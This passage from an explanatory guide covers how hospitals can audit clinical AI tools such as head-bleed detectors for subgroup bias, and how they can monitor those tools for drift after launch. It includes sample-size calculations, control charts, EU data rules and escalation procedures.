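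Any figure for a small group needs a range attached to it, usually a 95% confidence interval. If the hospital could repeat its audit many times, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true value. The number of true cases needed for a given margin of error is roughly:

true cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or about 139, patients who have the condition. If a group makes up 10% of patients and 5% of the group has the condition, only one patient in 200 counts towards that group's estimate, so the hospital needs about 27,800 patients in total.

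A department that scans 20 adults a day would take nearly four years to see that many. Even if 10% of scans showed a bleed, it would take almost two years, and the vendor may well have changed the model by then. Accepting a margin of 10 points cuts the requirement to about 35 cases.

Comparing two groups takes more cases again:

true cases in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

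Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. To distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%, the hospital needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 196 true cases in each group. If the larger group has nine times as many cases as the smaller one, about 133 cases in the smaller group are enough, but that still requires about 26,700 patients.

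False alarm rates are much easier to compare because most patients don't have the condition. In the same 10% group, the hospital would need fewer than 1,500 patients overall to estimate a false alarm rate of 10% to within 5 points. Small hospitals can usually do this part of the audit well.

To measure sensitivity with less work, the hospital can search its archive for past bleeds in the smaller group and in other patients, using the same method for both, and run only those scans through the tool. Samples collected this way make both sensitivities look too high, but the comparison between the groups should be less biased than either figure alone.

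Several published audits have too few cases to support their conclusions. *P-WIN deployment* reports on a tool that predicts deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The tool caught 83% of events in White patients and 57% in Black patients. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07), and the paper concludes that the tool "exhibited fairness". But the confidence interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, which suggests only about 15 to 20 events in that group. An audit that small could easily miss a serious gap, and a difference of 26 points should worry a hospital even without statistical significance.

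Small numbers can also make a tool look better for a group than it is. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* reports that sensitivity was highest among Asian and Pacific Islander patients, at 33% with the threshold set at the riskiest 1% of patients. The published percentages imply 7 of 21 cancers, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 55%. The group had few cases, even though the study covered roughly 340,000 people, because pancreatic cancer is rare.

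Comparing many groups produces false leads. If a hospital compares ten groups and the tool works equally well for all of them, the chance that at least one comparison looks significant is about 40%. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of a research model that predicts deaths in intensive care, flagged five subgroups without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Such flags are useful as a list of subgroups to check again on new patients.

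### What an audit costs

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports how long a full audit took at Stanford. The audit covered Epic's End-of-Life Index, which estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year, and a similar model that Stanford had built. The hospital wanted to know which patients to offer a conversation about their wishes for future care.

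Waiting to see which patients died would have taken one or two years, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within that time, and counted "no" as a positive case. This made the audit feasible but weakened the reference standard. In earlier studies, the sensitivity of doctors' answers, checked against actual deaths, ranged from 12% to 93%.

In the cancer wards, the Epic model flagged 28 of the 105 cases that doctors considered high-risk, or 27%. It flagged 2 of the 22 such cases among Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "Other", and none of the 13 among men in that group, a gap that an audit by sex alone would not have found.

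Lu and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but their method sometimes produced intervals that went below 0% or above 100%. A standard formula gives a range of about 3% to 28% for 2 out of 22, which just includes the overall figure. Two oncologists supplied all the answers, and some patients appeared more than once. The team thought it more likely that the model had underestimated these patients' risk, but could not rule out that the doctors had overestimated it. The result is a good reason to collect more cases but not yet firm evidence of a gap.

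The audit took an average of 115 person-hours per setting (88 in the cancer wards, 111 in general hospital medicine and 145 in primary care), over 8 to 10 months. On average, analysis took 48 hours, asking clinicians for their answers took 24, and organising chocolates to thank them took another 24. The clinicians needed a few hours to answer. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take about 75 hours because they could reuse their code.

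The sample-size calculation was for calibration across all patients, and by that standard 19 patients were enough in the cancer wards. A hospital that copied this sample size would learn almost nothing about performance in its patient subgroups.

Other health systems have since audited their own models. Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, assessed two models in the record system of NYC Health + Hospitals, New York's public hospital network. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* checked a model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned admissions. At the same predicted level of use, Asian American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients visited the emergency department more often than White patients did. A hospital with the scores can find this kind of gap without seeing inside the model.

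### Missing and wrong ethnicity records

Eight of the ten clinicians and programme leads whom Lu and colleagues surveyed named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) collects American evidence of the problem. One New York healthcare system had no race or ethnicity on file for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients. At two clinics in the city, 33% and 22% of the patients surveyed described their race or ethnicity differently from the clinic's records. Staff have sometimes guessed it from a patient's surname or appearance. Records for White and Black patients tend to be more consistent than those for other groups.

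Errors in recording patients' groups usually make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose a tool catches 90% of bleeds in one group and 70% in another, and a third of the patients recorded in the second group really belong to the first. The audit will find that the tool catches about 77% of bleeds in the second group, so the gap will appear to be 13 points instead of 20. This assumes that the recording errors are random. If staff are more likely to guess a patient's group when the patient arrives unconscious, the records will be least accurate for the sickest patients, and the audit could overstate or understate the gap.

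Patients with no recorded ethnicity should form their own group in the results. Leaving them out assumes they resemble everyone else. The hospital can also ask a sample of patients how they describe themselves and use the answers to estimate how often its ethnicity records are wrong, which takes much less work than correcting every record.

Some hospitals cannot measure a model's performance by ethnicity or socioeconomic status because their records lack this information. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* used Jordanian records that include neither, so the researchers could only compare men and women. The model caught 90% of true cases in men and 76% in women, but it wrongly flagged about half of the men without the condition.

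### What European law allows

EU law treats ethnicity as a special category of personal data, so a hospital may process it only if an exception applies. Until 2026, the AI Act's exception for detecting bias covered only vendors of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers such as hospitals because, according to a recital, bias can also result from what deployers do. The change is already in force, so hospitals need not wait for the high-risk duties to begin before using the exception.

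The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* sets strict conditions:

- The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.
- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The hospital must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and strict access controls.
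- No other party may receive the data or have access to it.
- The hospital must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records must explain why the processing was necessary.

Article 4a helps a hospital that already records ethnicity by offering a legal basis for an audit that lawyers might otherwise have blocked. It helps much less if the hospital has never recorded ethnicity and would first have to ask patients. The article also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias, so a hospital can choose not to.

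The ban on sharing is the most awkward condition because it appears to stop a hospital from sending patient-level ethnicity data to the vendor or to a group of hospitals. Sending totals, such as "22 cases, 2 flagged", should be easier, though very small totals can identify people. The hospital can also keep totals to compare with next year's audit after it has deleted the individual records.

Audits by age and sex don't need ethnicity data, but they still use diagnoses, which are also special category data. Hospitals often have other legal grounds for using diagnoses to check the quality of care, and the data protection officer should confirm which ground applies.

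### Pooling cases and altering inputs

If one hospital has too few cases, several can pool theirs. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, used 10.6 million discharges from Maryland and Florida, which is enough for most groups. But they tested readmission models that they could run on discharge records. A head-bleed tool can't be run on those records, so hospitals pooling cases would have to collect the tool's output at every site.

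The hospitals must also use the same reference standard, the same version of the tool and comparable thresholds. Differences in how hospitals record ethnicity are a further difficulty. In an American project that combined intensive care records, Tsalidis and colleagues found that some sites offered more than 100 ethnicity subcategories, and that sites recorded multiracial patients in different ways.

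Pooling can also create a gap between patient groups that exists at none of the hospitals. If one group mostly attends a hospital where the tool works badly for everyone, the combined figures will show that gap. The participants should therefore compare the groups within each hospital first, then average the differences.

Testing a tool with altered inputs requires far fewer patients than comparing its performance across patient groups. If the tool takes sex or ethnicity as an input, the hospital can edit that entry in a stored record, run the tool again and see whether the score changes. If the tool reads scans, the hospital can add noise to a scan to imitate an older scanner and check whether the tool still finds the bleed.

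If changing the ethnicity entry in a patient's record changes the score, the entry matters. An unchanged score is only weak evidence that the tool treats ethnic groups alike, because the tool may use other inputs that vary with ethnicity. Kusner and Loftus, in a comment article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, since few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

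Synthetic patients or scans could add cases to a small group, but the program that generates them has to learn from real cases. If it has seen few bleeds in the group, its artificial ones will probably resemble those of other patients. A tool that fails on synthetic scans is worth investigating, but passing is weak evidence that it works on real patients. A European hospital could record these limitations as part of its case for using real ethnicity data under Article 4a.

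### Causes inside the hospital

When a tool performs worse for one patient group than another, the hospital should look first for causes it can check itself, such as differences between scanners. For example, a tool might catch 95% of bleeds on scans from a newer machine and 75% on scans from an older one, whoever the patient is. If the two groups mostly attend different sites, and those sites use different machines, the scanners alone could produce the gap.

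| | Newer scanner | Older scanner | All bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 76 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 91 of 100 |
| Group B | 19 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 79 of 100 |

The audit shows a 12-point performance gap between the patient groups, but the gap disappears when patients scanned on the same machine are compared. The hospital can fix this by changing the older scanner's settings or replacing it. In practice, splitting the results by scanner leaves very few cases in some subgroups, so the results are rarely this clear.

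Referral patterns can have the same effect. If patients from one district arrive later, their bleeds may look different on the scan. Age can matter too. *Prediction of Influenza Complications* found that a model flagged at-risk White patients more reliably than at-risk Black patients, but the difference was no longer significant between patients of the same age. Even if age explains this difference, the model still missed at-risk Black patients more often in practice. A gap between White and Asian patients remained after matching by age (40% against 26%).

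Gaps can also come from the measurements and records that a tool uses. Dambha-Miller and colleagues cite a study of 10,789 patients in which pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed low oxygen in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients. These errors will carry over into a deterioration model that relies on the readings. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes asthma models that performed worse for the poorest children, partly because 41% of those children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children.

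The reference standard may be more accurate for some groups than others. Sepsis-3 relies on doctors' orders, so if doctors tend to overlook sepsis in one group, the missed patients don't count as cases, and the tool's failure to flag them doesn't count as an error. The best check is for clinicians to review a random sample of records from each group, including those of patients without a sepsis label.

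### Why the training data usually remain a suspicion

If the gap persists after these checks, training data are a plausible cause. The vendor may have had few cases from the group, labelled them less accurately, or trained the model to predict the wrong thing. The missed cases look the same to the hospital whichever of these is responsible. Even if the vendor disclosed that the group made up 2% of its training data, that would not prove that the shortage caused the gap. The best test is to retrain the model with more cases from the group and see whether the gap shrinks, and normally only the vendor can do that.

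*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case of bias in a healthcare algorithm, a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra support. The bias was not caused by a shortage of Black patients in the training data. The study compared scores with health records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one hospital, where patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

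A hospital with the scores and its own records could have found that gap. To explain it, the researchers needed to know that the model predicted the cost of care. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the model gave them lower scores. An audit that checked the scores only against later costs would have found little wrong.

Dambha-Miller and colleagues discuss this case as an example of unrepresentative training data, which is misleading. Adding more Black patients would have taught the model the same pattern, because their records would have shown the same gap in spending.

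Only the manufacturer could fix the bias, because hospitals could not change the prediction target in the vendor's product. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the bias on more than 3.5 million patients nationally, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with health. This cut the bias by 86% on one measure.

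### When the hospital cannot repair the gap

The hospital should first ask whether the worse-served group is better or worse off than it would be without the tool. Suppose every head scan used to wait 30 minutes, and with the tool, flagged scans wait 5 minutes and the rest wait 35. If the tool catches 90% of bleeds in one group and 78% in another, patients with bleeds wait 8 minutes on average in the first group and about 12 in the second. The second group gains less, but switching the tool off would make patients with bleeds in both groups wait longer. In the programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, places were limited, so keeping the score unchanged did direct harm by giving healthier White patients places that sicker Black patients then could not have.

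If the tool is worth keeping, the hospital can reduce the harm from missed bleeds. A maximum waiting time for every unflagged scan helps patients in any group whose bleeds the tool misses, and it doesn't depend on ethnicity records. The hospital can also tell radiologists which patients the tool performs poorly for, so that they don't take a missing alert as reassurance.

Where the vendor allows it, the hospital can also lower the threshold for everyone and accept the extra false alarms. Separate thresholds by age or sex are more precise, and the Jordanian study suggests them for men and women. Separate thresholds by ethnicity are much riskier, because ethnicity records are often wrong and treating patients differently on that basis may be unlawful.

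If the gap is large, the hospital can restrict the tool to the patients for whom it works, or suspend it. An age limit is simple to apply. Excluding an ethnic group would deny those patients a service that others receive, so suspending the tool for everyone is usually better.

The hospital should send the vendor its counts for each group, along with the tool's version and the dates, and ask how many cases from each group were in the training and test data. The vendor can check the finding against data from its other customers, which no single hospital can do. The hospital should also add new cases to its own counts each year while the version stays the same, because a gap that cannot be confirmed with 22 cases may be clear with 150.

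## Monitoring accuracy once the tool is in use

A tool that does well in a local test can get worse later, even if the vendor changes nothing, because the patients, the scanners and the way staff keep records all change. Drift is a change over time in a tool's inputs, outputs or accuracy. *Evaluation and Monitoring* describes three possible causes. The patients can change, for example when a new referral pattern brings in older people. The link between the inputs and the disease can change, as it did for many clinical models during the COVID-19 pandemic. A data feed can also break, for example when a hospital reconfigures its record system and a field the model relies on goes blank.

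Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025) write in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)* that most customers of commercial AI tools cannot independently measure performance or drift and rely on the vendor. But a hospital can find several warning signals in its own systems without access to the model, although the earliest signals are the weakest evidence about accuracy.

| Signal | Typical delay | What it detects | What it misses |
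|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime and missing inputs | Minutes to a day | Broken connections, blank or late data | A tool that runs normally but gives wrong answers |
| Input mix | Days to weeks | New scanners, different patients | Whether the change affects accuracy |
| Output rate | About a week | Sudden jumps or falls in flagging | Small changes, and errors that cancel out |
| Override rate | Weeks | Outputs that staff reject | Missed cases, and staff who have stopped checking |
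| Sampled expert review | Weeks to months | Missed cases and false alarms | Rare errors |
| Accuracy against later diagnoses | Days to months | A real fall in accuracy | Patients who go elsewhere, and events that treatment prevented |

### Broken feeds and changing inputs

The first check is whether the tool is running at all. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 imaging algorithms it built itself. For two of them, the weekly number of runs fell to zero. In one case, the text label for a type of MRI scan had changed, so the routing software no longer recognised the scans. In the other, a change to the technical systems had broken the routing. A hospital can monitor a vendor's tool in the same way, because it knows how many scans it sent and how many results came back.

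Missing and late inputs matter most for tools that read the patient record. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four tools for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation, which left the models and their thresholds unchanged. One of them predicted deterioration on the wards. Its AUC was 0.82 before launch, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Its calibration slope fell sooner and further, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. (The ideal slope is 1. A lower figure means that the tool's high risks are too high and its low risks too low.)

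In all four tools, calibration was worse in periods when more inputs were missing, but it had little association with shifts in patients' demographics. The study had one author and covered four tools at one organisation, so it cannot establish that the missing data caused the decline. Still, a hospital that has the vendor's list of inputs, which it needs for this check, can count blank inputs the same day, whereas these tools' outcomes took between one day and eight weeks to reach the records.

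To monitor the input mix, the hospital compares recent patients and scans with those from its local test. For a numeric variable such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 40% of patients in the local test were under 60 and 52% of this month's are, the gap at that age is 12 percentage points. With 100 patients in each period, a gap of up to about 19 points could arise by chance. With 10,000 in each, a gap of 2 points is statistically significant, although it would hardly affect a head-bleed tool. The hospital should therefore decide how large a change matters and not rely on statistical significance alone. For categories, a simpler alert works. For example, Mayo's system raises one whenever a new scanner model appears.

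Images are harder to compare. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) simulated monitoring after launch by running two commercial chest X-ray tools on archived X-rays at two NHS trusts (UK hospital groups). A separate image model from Microsoft turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and the monitoring software flagged X-rays whose numbers were far from those of a typical one. It flagged few, and most of them had image quality problems that staff could correct. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring software.

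### Charting the flag rate

A control chart plots a figure such as the weekly flag rate against the range that chance alone would normally produce. Suppose a head-bleed tool normally flags 8% of scans, and the hospital scans 1,000 patients a week. The standard error, which measures how much the weekly rate varies by chance, is:

standard error = √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0086, or 0.86 percentage points

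The usual limits are three standard errors above and below the expected rate, which gives 5.4% and 10.6%. If nothing changes, the rate should fall outside these limits about once every seven years. A department with 200 scans a week would have wider limits of 2.2% and 13.8%.

If the rate falls outside the limits, something has changed, though perhaps only the patients. Staying within the limits is weak evidence that the tool is still accurate. This example assumes that 60 of the 1,000 weekly scans show a bleed.

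| | At launch | More misses | More misses and more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 54 | 36 | 36 |
| False alarms | 26 | 26 | 44 |
| Flag rate | 8.0% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 68% | 58% | 45% |

In the second column, the tool misses 24 bleeds a week instead of 6, but the flag rate is still inside the limits. It would fall below 5.4% by chance in about one week in six, so the chart would take around six weeks to raise an alarm. In the third column, the extra false alarms exactly replace the lost correct ones, so the flag rate doesn't change and the chart can't detect the problem. This could happen if a new scanner made bleeds look fainter and produced more artefacts.

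### Cumulative sums for slow change

A control chart shows each week's result separately, so it is poor at detecting small, persistent changes. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the weekly shortfalls. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct declining performance, recommends CUSUM charts for subtle, gradual shifts.

With 80 flags expected a week, the hospital could keep this running total:

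new total = old total + (80 − 4 − this week's flags), or zero if the result is negative

Subtracting 4 from each week's shortfall in flags stops ordinary variation from building up in the running total. If the tool's flag rate slips from 8% to 7%, it produces about 70 flags a week instead of 80, and the total grows by about 6 a week. With an alarm limit of 40, the chart raises an alarm in about the seventh week, while the ordinary control chart would take eight or nine months on average. These settings would give a false alarm about once in ten years. The hospital needs a second running total to detect increases in the flag rate.

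Luis and colleagues used a version that compares each output with what the patient's age and sex would predict. They tuned it to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive finding, and most findings stayed stable. Adjusting for age and sex helps avoid an alarm if the hospital starts seeing older patients, but it would not prevent one in a winter with unusually many pneumonia cases.

### Overrides and sampled review

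The override rate is the share of outputs that clinicians reject or change. *Evaluation and Monitoring* attributes a high rate to either an inaccurate tool or an accurate one whose outputs reach staff in an unhelpful way. In the two tools that recorded how staff responded to alerts, Kopanitsa found no clear association between those responses and calibration.

A falling override rate is also ambiguous. Luis and colleagues asked eight readers to accept or reject the tools' findings at ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed steady at one trust and rose at the other. The tools had probably not improved, because the vendors did not update them during the study and the X-rays were a random selection from one stored collection. Luis and colleagues interpret the rise as readers checking less carefully, but the readers may instead have learned when to rely on the tools. With four readers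 at each trust, either explanation is possible.

Overrides also provide very little information about missed bleeds, so the hospital has to keep rereading a random sample of unflagged scans, as in the local test. A hospital that rereads 20 scans a week would find about five misses in three months if 2% contain a missed bleed, as in Poitiers, and about ten if the miss rate had doubled. Sampled review is therefore a quarterly check for most hospitals, but it measures the miss rate, which matters most for a triage tool.

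### Comparing outputs with later diagnoses

A radiologist reads every head scan whether or not the tool flags it, so the diagnosis is usually available soon. But the reports are free text, and reading thousands of them by hand takes too long. Two American teams used large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to read the reports.

In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues applied the method to Aidoc's head-bleed tool, using 332,809 scans from 37 radiology practices. To check the language model, the team manually reviewed 200 scans and their reports and found that it had missed only one bleed described in a report. But all 200 came from the 13,569 scans that Aidoc's tool had flagged, so the review provides little evidence of how well the method finds bleeds that the tool missed.

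Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, had nine language models read the conclusions of 29,766 head scan reports from 14 hospitals, and used the models' majority vote to score a Viz.ai tool. Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports, mostly those where the tool and the models disagreed. They judged 14% of these too ambiguous or incomplete to classify, often because of phrases such as "no change".

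The tool's score depended on which language models it was compared with. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.57 against all nine models and 0.52 against GPT-4o alone, with the same scans and the same answers from the tool. A hospital that changes its language model halfway through the year could mistake the difference for drift.

The radiologists in this study could see the tool's result when they wrote their reports. If a missing alert led a radiologist to overlook a bleed, the report would agree with the tool and the comparison would count the miss as a correct answer. Rereading a sample of scans would catch some of these errors. The study also did not record how many scans the tool failed to process, so its figures leave out those failures.

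Records of later diagnoses can be incomplete too. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes monthly checks of a readmission score at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The hospital's records may not include readmissions to other hospitals, which would make the score seem to overestimate the risk.

### When treatment prevents the predicted event

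Comparing predictions with outcomes gives misleading results if the predictions lead to treatment that works. Suppose a deterioration tool raises alerts for 200 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Its positive predictive value is 50%. Staff respond and prevent 40 of the deteriorations. Only 60 of the 200 patients then deteriorate, so the apparent positive predictive value is 30%, although the tool is unchanged.

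*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls this becoming a "victim of its own success". A hospital that accepted the 30% without accounting for this effect might switch off a tool that was preventing 40 deteriorations. Head-bleed detection largely avoids the problem, because treating a patient does not change a scan already taken.

A harmful tool can also look accurate, and this error is more dangerous. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients whom a tool predicts will die, more of those patients will die and the predictions will seem correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a tool can keep its accuracy after launch while causing harm, and that worse discrimination can be a sign of benefit. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) conclude in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do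 not reflect an expected reduction* that ordinary accuracy figures from past records can be used to estimate how much a tool reduces bad outcomes only if certain assumptions hold.

Researchers have proposed several corrections, and each has a cost.

- **Withholding some alerts at random.** The patients without alerts show how accurate the tool is, because it did not affect their care. But some of them may be harmed for lack of an alert, which is hard to justify once staff depend on the tool.
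- **Monitoring only untreated patients.** Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a cumulative-sum chart for this. It works if doctors' choice of whom to treat depends only on recorded information, or if any hidden bias in that choice stays constant. As doctors trust the tool more, they leave fewer high-risk patients untreated and the chart takes longer to detect a decline.
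- **Adding back the prevented cases.** Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, estimate how many events the alerts prevented and correct the figures accordingly. The method recovered the true accuracy in simulations, but it needs a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works.
- **Tracking patient outcomes.** A hospital can watch the overall rate of deterioration. But the rate also changes with the seasons and other changes in care, and it may not improve if staff ignore an accurate tool.

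For the deterioration tool, the correction by Ansari and colleagues amounts to:

true positive predictive value = apparent value + (share of all patients in whom alerts prevented the event ÷ share of all patients with an alert)

In this example, the corrected value is 30% + (4% ÷ 20%), or 50%. To estimate the 4%, the hospital compares treatment before and after launch. If it treated 100 of every 1,000 patients before and 200 afterwards, and treatment lowers the risk of deterioration by 40 percentage points on average, the extra treatment prevents about 40 cases per 1,000 patients, or 4%. If the true effect of treatment were 30 points, the corrected value would be 45%. The hospital also has to assume that no unrecorded factor distorts its estimate of the treatment effect, and no test can confirm that.

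If the tool influences care only through its alerts, the share of unflagged patients who deteriorate needs no correction for that influence. The hospital can track this share from its own records.

*From model failure to system harm* cites a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive values fell over time while false positives rose. Taken alone, such a decline could mean that the model was getting worse or that staff were acting on its predictions.

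### Stanford's ensemble monitoring model

All the signals so far describe groups of patients. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor, built at Stanford University, that assesses each head scan as it arrives. It needs only the scan and the vendor tool's yes-or-no answer.

The monitor consists of five neural networks that the team trained to detect head bleeds, using up to 18,370 scans from a public competition. Each network reads the scan separately. Based on how many agree with the vendor's tool, the monitor recommends that the radiologist have more, similar or less confidence in the tool's answer. For a flagged scan, confidence drops if two or fewer networks agree. For an unflagged scan, it drops only if all five networks detect a bleed.

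The team tested the monitor on 2,919 Stanford scans, 45% of them with bleeds, alongside an FDA-cleared commercial tool. In 51% of cases, all five of the monitor's networks agreed with the tool and it was right. In 138 cases, about 5%, all five agreed with the tool and it was wrong.

Most of the commercial tool's errors were missed bleeds. The published counts imply that it missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, or 40%. In 117 of those cases, all five networks also found nothing, so the monitor would have shown the radiologist increased confidence in a wrong answer. Many of these 117 bleeds were extremely subtle. Fang and colleagues are particularly concerned about this false reassurance.

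The monitor's benefit depended on how common bleeds were and on the tool's output. The team rebalanced the test set to simulate different settings and assumed that radiologists would correct every error they reviewed.

| Share of scans with a bleed | Flagged scans: gain in accuracy | Flagged scans: needless reviews | Unflagged scans: gain in accuracy | Unflagged scans: needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
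| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gains are measured against the tool's own accuracy. When bleeds are rare, the monitor is very good at picking out doubtful alerts but adds least for unflagged scans. At Stanford, 6.5% of emergency scans showed a bleed, which is close to the bottom row. In an emergency department, the monitor would therefore mostly spare radiologists false alarms and do little about missed bleeds.

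A hospital that wanted to copy the design would need labelled scans, computing equipment and people who can train such networks. The licence for the public scans allows only academic and non-commercial use. Fang and colleagues do not know whether the vendor trained its tool on the same scans. If it did, the monitor and the tool could make the same mistakes. The researchers suggest tracking the level of agreement between the two over weeks to detect drift, but they did not test this.

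Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that performance also differed by gender, age and race. They argue that hospitals cannot do all the monitoring themselves and that regulators should consider requiring vendors to make monitoring possible. They suggest that a body such as the American College of Radiology could oversee monitoring through accreditation.

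### Checking generated text

When a tool writes text, such as a draft discharge letter or a summary of a telephone call, a reviewer has to compare the text with the recording or the patient's notes. A summary that leaves out an allergy can still read well, and tracking the number and length of summaries does not reveal omissions or invented symptoms.

Sampling is the simplest method, but it often misses rare errors. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error and a reviewer checks 50 a week, the reviewer will find one a week on average, but none in about a third of weeks. Even if 300 sampled summaries contain no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The hospital can make better use of the same effort by sampling more heavily where an error would do the most harm, such as in summaries that list medicines.

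A second language model can check every summary against its source and pass the doubtful ones to a person. The studies by Rohren and Flanders are only indirect evidence for this, because their language models read radiologists' reports rather than checking text written by AI, but they give some idea of the error rates to plan for. In the study by Flanders, Peng and colleagues, the best single model found 85% of the bleeds described in the reports and correctly identified 72% of the reports without one. Those reports were unusually hard, so the model should do better on ordinary ones.

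Suppose a checking model reviewed 1,000 summaries, 20 of them with a serious error, and caught 17 of the errors but wrongly flagged about 274 sound summaries. A person would then read about 291 summaries instead of 1,000, but would not see the three with errors that the checker had passed. To find out what the checker misses, the hospital has to sample the summaries it passes.

Two models can also make the same mistake. In the study by Flanders, Peng and colleagues, the language models often classified swelling or blood on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, partly because the instructions did not exclude scalp findings. A majority vote does not help when most of the models make the same mistake. Using a checking model from a different company probably reduces this risk but won't remove it. The Stanford team trained its five networks independently, but they still shared some of the vendor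 tool's errors.

### What should follow an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone is required to act on it. *Evaluation and Monitoring* advises hospitals to set the criteria for taking a tool offline when they launch it, before a problem arises and people disagree about what to do. The rules for a head-bleed tool might look like this.

| Trigger | Who acts | First steps |
|---|---|---|
| No results for an hour | IT support | Tell radiologists to use the ordinary queue, then check the connection |
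| Flag rate or cumulative sum outside its limit | Radiology lead for the tool | Look for new scanners or patient groups, then reread recent unflagged scans |
| Tool flagged fewer than 80% of the last 50 bleeds | Radiology lead and patient safety team | Warn radiologists, reread more scans, question the vendor |
| Tool flagged fewer than 70% of the last 50 bleeds | Named senior clinician | Suspend the tool, then investigate |

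The two sensitivity limits in this example, 80% and 70%, allow for chance. A tool with a true sensitivity of 87% would score below 80% in about 1 in 20 batches of 50 bleeds, which is too often to switch it off each time. It would score below 70% in fewer than 1 in 2,000 batches. If its true sensitivity had dropped to 60%, it would score below 70% in about 9 in 10 batches. A cluster of unexplained misses that harmed patients should also be enough to suspend the tool, whatever the percentages, and EU law will require suspension on reasonable suspicion of a risk.

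The investigation should start with the causes that are quickest to check. At Mayo, staff report errors through the hospital's IT ticket system, which sorts them by severity and passes them to people who look for the cause. When the MRI tool stopped receiving scans, the team traced their route from the scanner and asked the technologists what had changed. If the hospital finds no cause in its own systems, it should ask the vendor about recent changes to the model.

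An investigation also needs records. Luis and colleagues lost part of their results because the monitoring platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and they tried to extract one trust's data after that. A slow decline in accuracy may not raise an alarm for months, which is another reason for the hospital to keep its own archive of inputs, outputs and version numbers.

If the misses come from one scanner, the hospital can stop sending scans from that machine instead of suspending the whole tool. Before switching a suspended tool back on, the hospital should run it silently until enough new bleeds have come through to check that the repair worked. Sometimes it is better to retire the tool. The Mayo team formally withdrew one of its disconnected algorithms after finding that a working alternative existed.

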